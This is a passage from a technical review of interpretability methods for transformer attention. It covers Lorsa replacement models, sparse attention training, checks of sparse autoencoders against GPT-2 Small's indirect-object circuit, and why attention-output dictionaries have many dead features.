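He and colleagues first tried sparsifying a whole model on a toy transformer, and they report in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper that this revealed clean global circuits. A global circuit describes how a model's units connect in general, while an attribution graph covers a single prompt. The result shows that the approach can work in principle, but errors have much less room to build up from layer to layer in a small model.

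In February 2026, according to the release notes for its software library *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with MLP transcoders and called the result a complete replacement model. In April, Lin and colleagues announced that anyone could use such a model on Neuronpedia to generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

The graphs show Lorsa heads as triangles and MLP features as circles. When a user selects a Lorsa head, Neuronpedia lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, both as pairs and individually. A feature's individual, or marginal, contribution is the sum of its contributions across all its pairs. In the "Aunt Mary" table, for example, "Mary" has a marginal contribution of $3.0 + 0.4 = 3.4$. Marginal contributions make a long list of pairs easier to read, but a feature with large positive and negative contributions could have a total near zero.

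These graphs are simpler than those of Kamath and colleagues because nobody has to work out which original heads carried an edge. But they explain the attention patterns Lorsa learned, which may differ from those in the original model. Because Lorsa heads share QK circuits, some of the listed features may matter only to other heads in the group.

Errors could also accumulate across layers, as they did with the attention replacements that Kamath and colleagues tried. If the error terms make up much of a query or key, the listed feature pairs will explain only a small part of the attention score.

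### Training the model to attend sparsely

All these methods look for a simpler description of an existing model. It is also possible to change the model so that its attention becomes simpler. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every possible connection between a query and a key, then continued to train the model. The gate $G_{ij}^h$ is either 0 or 1, and the head's output becomes

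$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}^h\, A_{ij}^h\, v_j^h.$$

During training, each gate opens at random with a probability that depends on the product of the query and key. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss at or below a chosen target. The penalty on open gates rises when the loss is below the target and falls when it is above. The remaining attention weights no longer have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move can output zero instead of attending to a sink.

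Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 and to the open model OLMo-7B. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo kept 0.44%. The average GPT-2 head has far fewer than one open connection per token, so on most tokens it moves no information. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo.

The percentages overstate how much simpler the models became, because softmax gives every permitted connection in an ordinary model some weight, however tiny. Circuit sizes are a better measure. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, explaining 90% of its preference for the correct letter took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across the main tests on both models, including indirect object identification, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

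Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution along an edge. The larger reduction in pairs suggests that sparse training mainly reduces how many tokens each head connects. Sparse training also reduced the time to analyse a graph from several hours to several minutes, because a closed connection has an attribution of exactly zero and can be skipped.

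One prompt was "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. All five attended directly from the last token to "large". Features for "opposite" and "large" contributed to their keys, while their queries depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens. Kamath and colleagues also found that "opposite" features contributed to attention in their French example, but through the queries. The two models are very different, so they may really find opposites differently.

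Draye and colleagues show that a model can reach nearly the same loss with very few connections, and they suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. But they updated all of GPT-2's weights, so the remaining connections and the MLPs may now do work that the closed connections used to do. A clear circuit in the sparse model is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers would still have to test it there. This matters much less to someone who plans to use the sparse model itself.

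*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models from the start with most of their weights set to zero, using Python code as the training data. This leaves no original model to explain, but each new model requires its own full training run.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) starts from an existing model to avoid training a sparse one from scratch. It replaces all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small with products of sparse matrices. This gave a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after fine-tuning the remaining nonzero values. A model trained from scratch with about the same number of active weights reached 3.45 but used 140 times as much training text. Ablating the circuits found in the model trained from scratch barely harmed its performance on indirect object identification, whereas ablating those found in the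 decomposed GPT-2 harmed performance on all four tasks. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the circuits may differ from those in the original GPT-2 Small.

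## Checking the dictionaries against known circuits

Nobody has a list of the units that a trained attention layer uses, so researchers can't check a dictionary directly. They can partly check it against a circuit found by other means. If earlier experiments established that a layer passes on certain information, a good dictionary for that layer should contain a feature for it, and removing that feature should have the effect expected from the circuit. When the dictionary and the circuit disagree, either could be wrong, so resolving the disagreement requires an experiment that relies on neither.

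### The indirect object circuit, head by head

Most of these checks use the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 Small. For the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to", the correct answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues assigned these heads to the circuit's seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
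| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The last token | Fetch the signal that "John" is a repeat |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | The last token | Copy the name if the main name movers fail |
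| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The last token | Lower the score of the copied name |

The S-inhibition heads connect the two halves of the circuit. They receive the repeat signal through V-composition, in which one head's output becomes part of the value that a later head moves. They then influence the name movers through Q-composition, in which one head's output changes a later head's queries. Wang and colleagues found this second link by patching only the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect, and patching all four together showed that they cause the name movers to attend more to "Mary".

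The S-inhibition heads carry a token signal, which identifies the repeated name as "John", and a positional signal, which points to where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues showed that the positional signal matters, but left for future work whether it encodes the position of the first "John" in the text, its distance from the second, or something else.

### What the positional signal encodes

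Kissane and colleagues examined layers 5 and 6, which contain the induction heads. They measured the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. In layer 5, they replaced the concatenated head outputs with the SAE's features plus its error term, then set one feature at a time to zero.

Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had a minor effect by comparison. The same three features stood out when Kissane and colleagues removed features only from the values that the S-inhibition heads read, so they act along the route expected from the known circuit.

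All three features activate on repeated tokens and depend on an earlier "and". Two matter when the repeated name first appeared before "and", as in "John and Mary", and the third matters when it first appeared after, as in "Mary and John". Kissane and colleagues therefore proposed that the positional signal records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". The most important features in layers 3 and 6 had similar descriptions, although the researchers hadn't searched for this property.

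The induction heads should be able to detect "John and" because they attend to the token after the first "John", which here is "and".

The hypothesis came from reading examples of what activates the features, so Kissane and colleagues tested it without the SAE. They changed three things about each prompt at once:

1. They replaced every name with a different random name, which removes the token signal.
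2. They added filler text at the start, such as "It was a nice day", which shifts the position of every name.
3. They added filler text between the two occurrences of the repeated name, which changes the distance between them.

They altered the prompt but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". They then ran the model on the original prompt, replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with those from the altered prompt. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of zeroing these outputs and 100% is the result of leaving them unchanged.

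This result would also fit a simpler signal, such as "this was the first name in the sentence", because the three changes preserve the order of the names. A second test counts against that alternative. Kissane and colleagues changed only "and" to "alongside", leaving the names and their order unchanged, and the model kept just 43% of its logit difference. With other substitutes for "and", it kept between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus").

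The two tests together are strong evidence that the signal depends on "and". Kissane and colleagues also suggest that the position relative to "and" completely determines the signal, but the prompts with substitutes don't support this, because they still produce between about a third and two thirds of the effect. The token signal is unlikely to explain the remaining effect, because removing it along with the other two properties caused only a 7% drop. Perhaps similar words partly activate the same features. The related feature in layer 3 responds to "or" and "&" as well as "and".

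### How the name movers use the signal

Kissane and colleagues also traced one path from the layer 5 features through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9. They split the resulting attention scores into terms for pairs of features, with query-side features from the layer 5 SAE and key-side features from an SAE trained on the residual stream. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 prompts, while all the terms involving an SAE error explained about 15%. The eight pairs combine four query-side features for repeated tokens before or after "and" with two key-side features for names that follow "and".

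The pairs lower the attention to the name after "and" when it is the repeated name, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave", and raise it when it is the correct answer, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave". So on about half of the prompts, an "S-inhibition" head partly works by promoting the correct name. The features made it possible to correct the earlier description of the circuit because they separate two cases that a single label for the head had combined.

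The dictionaries don't cover the whole circuit equally well. When Kissane and colleagues inserted the reconstructions without their error terms, one layer at a time, those for layers 1 to 6 preserved the average logit difference, while those for layers 0, 7 and 8 lowered it noticeably. Reconstructions for layers 9 to 11 raised it, but they also moved the model's overall predictions far from the original ones. They suspect that the dictionaries for these layers lack features for the negative name movers, an omission that would inflate the score of the correct name.

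Kissane and colleagues then replaced all the layers that contain a given class of heads with reconstructions. The model could still do the task when these were the layers with previous-token or induction heads, but not when they were the layers with duplicate-token, S-inhibition or name mover heads. The researchers therefore couldn't trace a complete circuit of features from the names to the answer. They guess that the middle layers use general features such as "this token is a repeat", while later layers need a separate feature for each name. Such features are rare in ordinary text and so harder to learn.

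### A dictionary built from labels

Explaining three features doesn't measure how good a dictionary is overall. For that, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the circuit to build a second dictionary for comparison. They described each prompt by three attributes: the correct name (IO, for indirect object), the repeated name (S) and which of the two comes first (Pos). Every value of an attribute gets one feature. With $a$ for an activation, such as the output of one head, the feature for "the correct name is Mary" is

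$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

If some entry of the activation averages 1.0 over all prompts and 1.6 over prompts whose answer is "Mary", this feature has 0.6 in that entry. The reconstruction adds three features to the overall average:

$$\hat{a} = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}.$$

A researcher can make the model act as if the correct name were "Mike" by subtracting the "Mary" feature and adding the "Mike" feature. Makelov and colleagues built these labelled dictionaries for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads. They compared each edit with inserting the real activation from a prompt with the other name. The model made the same prediction in both cases more than 80% of the time. Edits to the repeated name were less informative, because the predictions mostly agreed even without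 an edit.

These checks matter because labels that seem natural to people may not match anything in the model. Makelov and colleagues also tried describing the prompts by the first, second and third name in the sentence, but this description approximated the model's behaviour poorly. They raise the same concern about other tests that score SAEs against concepts people have chosen.

The labelled dictionary also showed that the queries of name mover 10.0 contain the correct name as well as the other two attributes, apparently because name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have already written it at the last token. This lowers the head's attention to the correct name. Since the identity of each name reduces the head's attention to it, the head effectively relies on the order of the names to tell them apart. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 do not show this effect.

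### Approximation, control and interpretability

Makelov and colleagues then trained SAEs at the same places in the circuit and compared them with the labelled dictionaries on three tests. They trained some SAEs on IOI prompts alone and others on ordinary web text.

To test approximation, the researchers checked whether the model could do the task with reconstructions in place of the activations. They also removed the SAE's reconstruction, keeping only the average activation and the error term. If the model still performs well, the error term contains information that the dictionary missed.

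To test control, they removed or added only a few SAE features, choosing those that brought the activation closest to that of a prompt with the desired attribute. They also measured how much of the original reconstruction the edit removed, to guard against a dictionary with one feature for every combination of names and order. Swapping two such features would change "Mary" to "Mike" but would also overwrite everything else in the reconstruction.

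For interpretability, they compared the prompts that activate a feature with the prompts that have some property, using the $F_1$ score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of prompts activating the feature that have the property, and recall is the share of prompts with the property that activate the feature. The property could be a single attribute value, a combination of values or a group of names. The researchers also tested whether the features with high scores were the ones the model depended on.

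In the 2024 results, the SAEs trained on IOI prompts approximated the activations clearly, but not disastrously, worse than the labelled dictionaries. By changing two to six features, the researchers could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name. The SAEs trained on web text did worse on both tests. They often needed changes to 32 or more features for an edit to work reliably, and some edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction. They gave only about as much control as SAEs trained on IOI prompts with random directions that stayed fixed during training.

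Yet the same web-text SAEs had many interpretable features, and these matched the known roles of the heads. A dictionary can therefore contain interpretable features for a task without giving researchers a precise way to change the model's behaviour on it.

Makelov and colleagues had not tuned these SAEs much. In a follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), they searched more carefully among SAEs trained on IOI prompts. They also tried gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. With these changes, swapping just two features worked nearly as well as editing with the labelled dictionaries. TopK SAEs limited to three active features did even better in most cases. Sparsity was a better predictor of an edit's success than the share of the logit difference that the reconstruction recovered, which is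 a reason not to choose dictionaries by reconstruction quality alone.

In a revised paper with the original title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) confirmed that gated and TopK SAEs are competitive with the labelled dictionaries on control. This is a substantial improvement on the 2024 result, but it applies to SAEs trained on the test task itself. They trained the SAEs for 2,000 passes over 20,000 IOI prompts and picked the gated SAEs by how close their edits came to the target. They also set the limit of three active features because they knew the task has three attributes. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have none of this information.

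The revised paper adds two tasks. In one, GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. In 90% of cases, swapping two SAE features in each of seven heads gave the same prediction as inserting the real activations. Without any edit, the predictions matched in 38% of cases. These SAEs were also trained on the task's own prompts.

The other task was the only new one to test general-purpose dictionaries, in this case TopK SAEs trained on the model's general training data. A four-layer, 33-million-parameter model has to continue a story about a child who loves an animal and a sport after the words "really loved both". The researchers edited the residual stream instead of a head's output. Even changing eight SAE features didn't achieve the full effect of the labelled features.

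*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a later, broader suite of seven measures for SAEs, including how well features separate different concepts and how useful they are in practical applications. For attention, the tests by Makelov and colleagues remain the more direct comparison with a known circuit. But each of their attention SAEs covers a single head and can't contain a feature spread across several heads, so their scores don't carry over directly to dictionaries trained on the heads' concatenated outputs.

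### Feature occlusion and over-splitting

Comparing SAEs against labelled features exposed two failures, both in the queries of name mover 10.0. The first is feature occlusion, in which an SAE learns features for one attribute and largely misses another that is slightly weaker. These queries contain both the correct name and the repeated name, and the model uses both, since removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

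Makelov and colleagues counted a name as found if some SAE feature matched it with an $F_1$ score of at least 0.5. At the best sparsity setting, the SAEs found 81 to 85% of the correct names but only 5 to 10% of the repeated names. Neither increasing the dictionary from 1,024 to 8,192 features nor weakening the sparsity penalty helped much.

The labelled features for the correct names are slightly longer vectors than those for the repeated names, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that this was why the SAEs missed repeated names. They used the labelled dictionary to shrink the part of the activations that represents the correct name, then trained new SAEs. The more they shrank it, the more repeated names the SAEs found. Random features with the same lengths as the real ones produced a similar effect in a toy model. An SAE can therefore miss information that the model uses just because something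 else in the same activation is slightly larger.

The opposite failure is over-splitting, where an SAE represents one simple property with many features. The order of the names has only two possible values, yet the SAEs often used ten or more features for it. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with the same order, and the sets hardly overlapped. Makelov and colleagues found no clear meaning in how the features divided the prompts.

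The $F_1$ score underrates such features. A feature that activates only on prompts with the correct name first, but on just a tenth of them, reliably indicates the order. Yet its precision of 1 and recall of 0.1 give it an $F_1$ score of only 0.18.

SAEs trained from different random starting points or on different data split the order into features more similar than chance would explain, so the splits aren't just random errors. Makelov and colleagues also built a toy dataset with two clusters of points, for which the ideal dictionary would seem to need two features. A randomly initialised SAE with enough features can reach a lower training loss than that dictionary, whatever the strength of the L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. In such cases, more training won't remove the extra features, because they lower the loss.

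Attention dictionaries, by contrast, divide induction into features such as "'board' is next". Each feature has a clear meaning, even if the head performs one general operation.

### Known heads in Lorsa

The checks on low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) are less demanding. He et al. searched the Lorsa modules they had trained on Pythia-160M for head types described in earlier work. They ablated one Lorsa head at a time and measured the effect on a task where the known type should matter. The change could reach the output directly through the residual stream or through MLPs, but not through other attention heads.

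They also used a faster method based on gradients. If a Lorsa head writes the vector $o^m$, and $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the correct token's score with respect to that output, the head's attribution is

$$\text{attr}_m = o^m \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}.$$

This estimates how much the head raises the score of the correct token, without a separate run for every head.

The search found induction heads, name movers, successor heads, copy suppression heads and attention sinks. Lorsa head 6.2814 is a successor head that attends to the previous number and predicts the next one. Head 8.5963, a copy suppression head, attends to an earlier subject and makes the model less likely to repeat it. Head 10.4066 is an attention sink that attends to the marker at the start of the text. Most of the induction heads are narrower than the original type, with separate heads for surnames, "ve", abbreviations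 and Italian text.

Another Lorsa head, 5.3378, attends to the words before a bracket and predicts their abbreviation. He et al. note that original successor heads can also produce acronyms, so it is encouraging that Lorsa has separate heads for succession and acronyms. But these two Lorsa heads are in different layers, so they can't be parts of the same original head.

These examples show that Lorsa contains recognisable versions of known heads, but not how completely it covers each type. Each layer has about 6,000 Lorsa heads, so a search for a particular behaviour has many chances to find a match. He and colleagues don't report how much of the original model's induction or name moving these heads account for, and they didn't rebuild a whole circuit such as IOI from them.

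### The failed search for composition

The path patching in He et al. can also miss heads that work through other heads. A previous-token head contributes to induction by changing the keys of a later induction head, and an S-inhibition head works by changing the queries of a name mover. If the patching blocks a head's influence through later attention, it misses most of this effect. The method is therefore more likely to identify heads at the end of a circuit.

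He and colleagues looked separately for Lorsa heads linked by Q- or K-composition, but their early attempts failed. They had expected to find more cases of heads working together across layers, since Lorsa heads are finer-grained than the original ones. In K-composition, one head's output changes the keys of another, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual basis of induction.

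This gap is significant because K-composition is half of the best-known circuit in transformers. Lorsa seems to have the parts, but the connection between specific heads was missing. It has heads in layer 4 that respond to a particular previous token, such as "can" or "could", and the layer 5 head that performs induction for "you" relies on keys with information about the previous token.

The design of Lorsa may make this connection hard to find. An original previous-token head can write information about any token, while each Lorsa head writes in a single direction, so the link between two original heads could become many weak links between Lorsa heads. Sharing queries and keys among 64 heads would make the connection even harder to find. He and colleagues don't say why the search failed, so these explanations are untested.

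He et al. have since made some progress by finding clean global circuits in a toy transformer. In GPT-2 Small, Kissane et al. traced Q-composition between features, but they used the original weights of two heads that Wang et al. had already identified, so they didn't have to discover which heads were connected.

### Limits of the answer keys

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of heads. Comparing a dictionary with their description can confirm that it has features for what head 9.9 does, but the description doesn't include units that exist only across several heads. Such units are the main reason for decomposing the whole layer at once. A dictionary that recovered them correctly would not score higher for doing so, and one that simply gave each head its own set of features might score well.

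The original description of the circuit is also incomplete. Kissane and colleagues added detail about the positional signal, and both they and Makelov and colleagues found that some heads choose between names in ways the description had left out. If they had treated the description as final, they would have counted these findings as errors in the dictionaries. The "and" result is convincing because a test without the SAE supports it, as is the finding that two induction heads need matches of different lengths.

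A labelled dictionary has a similar limit, because the researcher chooses the attributes. Makelov and colleagues tried a version with a separate feature for each combination of name and position, such as "Mary, first" and "Mary, second". It gave almost the same reconstructions as the version with three independent attributes. A good approximation can rule out some descriptions of the task, but it can't always distinguish between those that remain.

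The tests cover a narrow range of models and tasks. The detailed results come mainly from GPT-2 Small, and the prompts follow a few fixed templates in which every name is a single token. Success in this setting is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters, or about behaviour that no template captures. Extending the test to a new task takes work because someone must first identify the right attributes without using the dictionary being tested.

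The IOI circuit has also become too well known to be a good test of some newer methods. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory, including individual head numbers. It correctly lists 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers and 10.7 as a negative name mover, but wrongly includes 7.6 among the S-inhibition heads. A language model used to explain a dictionary's features may therefore repeat the published account without using any evidence from the features.

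Even a perfect score on a known circuit would leave the rest of the dictionary unchecked. The SAEs for head 10.0 missed at least 90% of the repeated names. Nothing about the features they did find showed that others were missing, and Makelov and colleagues noticed only because they already knew that the head uses those names.

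## Low-dimensional attention outputs and features that never activate

Some faults in a dictionary can be found without checking it against a known circuit. The clearest example is a dead feature, which never activates. Dictionaries for attention outputs tend to have many more dead features than dictionaries for the residual stream. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (August 2025, revised February 2026), Wang and colleagues link this to the activations, which vary mainly along a limited set of directions.

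### Effective rank

Suppose we collect the attention outputs for many tokens and subtract their average. A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the outputs vary along them. Each singular value $s_k$ is proportional to the standard deviation along direction $k$.

The ordinary rank counts the singular values above zero, so a direction with almost no variation counts as much as the strongest one. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed a measure that takes the sizes into account. It turns the singular values into shares, computes the entropy of the shares and exponentiates it:

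$$p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr).$$

If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is $1.75 \ln 2$, so the effective rank is $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.4. Four equal singular values would give an effective rank of 4, and a single nonzero one would give 1.

Other measures give different numbers for the same data. Squaring the singular values first, to use variances instead of standard deviations, lowers the result in this example to 2.3. The stable rank, which divides the total variance by the largest single variance, is 1.4. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low stable ranks for queries, keys and values throughout Llama 70B, but this doesn't directly confirm the result for attention outputs.

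### Attention outputs compared with other activations

Wang and colleagues analysed 10 million activation vectors each from attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has an effective rank of about 2,500, or roughly 60% of its 4,096 dimensions. For MLP outputs and the residual stream, the figure is around 90%.

The variation in attention outputs declines gradually across directions, with no sharp cutoff, so the remaining 40% of directions are not all empty. About three quarters of the singular values are more than 1% of the largest one, compared with all of them for the other two types of activation.

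The weaker directions also matter little to the model's predictions. When Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest directions of the attention output, 39.1% of the dimensions were enough to reverse 99% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the output. MLP outputs needed 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%. The comparison with the residual stream probably understates the difference. Zeroing the residual stream destroys everything earlier layers have computed, so the unrecovered 1% is a larger increase in loss than for a single attention layer.

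Wang and colleagues call the pattern universal, but their own appendix contains exceptions. The table gives effective rank as a percentage of the model's width, always for a middle layer:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, mixed English text | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English text | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 65% | 88% | 91% |
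| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 44% | 58% | 39% |

The attention output is always below the MLP output, but in the last two rows the residual stream is lower still.

### What the output projection contributes

The attention output is $W_O z$, so its low effective rank could come from the concatenated head outputs $z$ or from the projection $W_O$. For any direction $e$ of length 1 in the residual stream, the variance splits into two factors:

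$$\mathrm{Var}(e \cdot W_O z) = \lVert v \rVert^2 \; \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \cdot z\right), \qquad v = W_O^{\top} e.$$

The factor $\lVert v \rVert^2$ measures how much the projection amplifies or shrinks this direction, and the other factor measures how much $z$ varies along the corresponding direction. Wang and colleagues found that the variance of $z$ largely determines the strongest directions of the output. The decline among the weakest directions comes mainly from the projection.

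The ICML 2026 version of the paper attributes the low rank to overlap between the directions that different heads write to. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each, which add up to exactly the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, so the heads can fill it evenly only if their directions don't overlap.

Suppose two heads each output one number, and the two numbers vary independently by the same amount. The effective rank of $z$ is then 2. If the heads write along directions 10 degrees apart, the output mostly reflects the sum of the two numbers, and their difference almost vanishes. The singular values of the output are in the ratio 1.41 to 0.12, so its effective rank is only 1.3.

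A low effective rank doesn't distinguish attention superposition, which Wang and colleagues mention as an intuitive explanation, from redundant heads or heads that independently write to the same direction. We would expect this kind of overlap in all three cases.

An SAE trained on $z$ has to reconstruct directions that the projection nearly removes, such as the difference between the two numbers in the example above. But $z$ has a higher effective rank than the attention output, which might leave fewer features dead. Wang and colleagues counted dead features in SAEs trained after the projection, so their rates may not apply to Gemma Scope or the GPT-2 Small dictionaries, which were trained on $z$.

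### How many features are dead

The Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B have 32,768 features and an L0 of 50. Wang and colleagues compared the number of dead features in these SAEs with the effective rank of the activations across all layers. Effective rank was low for the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two, and the SAEs for these activations also had the most dead features. The two MLP layers suggest that the pattern isn't just a difference between attention and everything else.

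Wang and colleagues then trained their own SAEs on three layers, with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. With 32,768 features, the shares of dead features were:

| Activation | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 15 attention | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 23 attention | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
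| Layer 7 residual | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15 residual | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23 residual | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Larger dictionaries have a higher share of dead features. For layer 7 attention with an L0 of 64, the share rises from 67% with 16,384 features to 83% with 65,536. The dictionary is four times as large, but the number of live features only about doubles, from 5,400 to 11,200.

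Effective rank isn't the only influence on the number of dead features. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32 one dictionary has 46% dead features and the other almost none. At an L0 of 128, attention layer 23 has more dead features than attention layer 15, even though layer 23 has the higher effective rank.

Training methods affect the share of dead features too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites two much larger dictionaries, one with 34 million features, of which about 65% were dead, and one that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 with 16 million features, of which only 7% were dead. The count also depends on how long researchers wait for a feature to activate. In the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), many features counted as dead did activate, but too rarely to be detected in the period the researchers used.

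### Why low rank might kill features

Wang and colleagues call low rank a key factor in feature death but do not establish the causal mechanism. They suggest it could involve competition between features or the way training proceeds.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how the competition could work in a TopK SAE. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. The pre-activation of a feature with weights $(0.8, 0.6)$ on these directions has a standard deviation of about 8, compared with about 1.4 for a feature with weights $(0.1, 0.995)$. The second feature rarely ranks among the $k$ largest, and a feature that never ranks among them gets no gradient, so training can't improve it directly.

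Simon and colleagues tested this on Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance. After they subtracted the mean, 73% of the features in an untrained SAE were dead. Gradually equalising the variances reduced that share to zero, which is good evidence that concentrated variance can cause dead features.

It is less clear that the same thing happens with attention outputs. Simon and colleagues saw a substantial share of features die this way only when the effective rank was below about 2% of the width. They calculate effective rank from variances, so their threshold isn't directly comparable with the 60% for attention outputs, but the gap is very large. If competition does cause features to die in attention outputs, it may act mostly during training.

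An average activation far from zero can also stop features from activating. A feature that points away from the average may have a negative pre-activation on every token, and it can recover only as training slowly moves the SAE's bias toward the average. Simon and colleagues eliminated these dead features by starting the bias at the centre of the activations. Wang and colleagues started their biases at zero, so an average far from zero could account for some of the dead features they associate with low rank. Simon and colleagues studied the residual stream, where the problem was mild in GPT-2 and Pythia, and did not test attention outputs. Training attention SAEs with and without a centred bias would help separate the two causes.

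### Starting features in the active subspace

An ordinary SAE starts with features that point in random directions across the whole space. The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, active subspace initialization, starts them in the directions along which the activations vary most:

1. Collect a sample of activations and subtract their mean.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions of greatest variation.
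3. Keep the strongest ones, by default 768 of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, as the columns of a matrix $V$.
4. Give each feature a random decoder direction $d_k$ and replace it with its projection $V V^{\top} d_k$, which removes any part outside the chosen directions.
5. Copy the decoder directions into the encoder, so that each feature initially reads the direction it writes.

Training then proceeds as usual, and features can move out of the subspace if that reduces the error. The method adds almost no compute. Starting with 256 to 2,048 directions worked well, but a random subspace made the results worse. The benefit therefore comes from choosing the right directions, not from using fewer of them.

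In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, the average number of dead features fell from 16,144 to 4. In layer 7, where the effective rank is lower, it fell from 25,836 to 5,308. Wang and colleagues suggest that 768 directions may be the wrong number for that layer.

For the largest dictionary, which had a million features, the drop from 87% dead features to less than 1% required both the new starting point and a different optimiser, SparseAdam. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients for every parameter. These go out of date while a feature is inactive, and when it next activates, the resulting update can be so large that it switches the feature off again. SparseAdam updates the averages and weights only for features that have a gradient. The overall drop can't be used to measure how many features die because of low rank, since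 SparseAdam fixes an unrelated problem.

The method brought little or no benefit when an SAE began with many active features per token and gradually became sparse, apparently because the features drifted out of the subspace before it became sparse. For such schedules, Wang and colleagues recommend training on a lower-dimensional version of the activations until the SAE is sparse enough. The method made little difference on the residual stream of the same layer, where they expected fewer dead features to begin with.

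### The same idea in Lorsa

Wang and colleagues also sharply reduced the number of dead heads in Lorsa by initializing its heads from the original attention heads. For the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they divided 32,768 Lorsa heads among the 32 original heads, 1,024 to each. They found the 128 directions that best describe what each original head reads, and initialized the reading vectors of the corresponding Lorsa heads from these. They then passed each reading vector through the original head's OV circuit to get the direction the Lorsa head writes. Using more or fewer than 128 directions didn't help.

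Each Lorsa head starts as a small part of one original head and may be more likely to stay within it, which could affect research on attention superposition. A count of how many original heads each Lorsa head draws on would be more convincing if random initialization gave a similar result.

### Whether the revived features are useful

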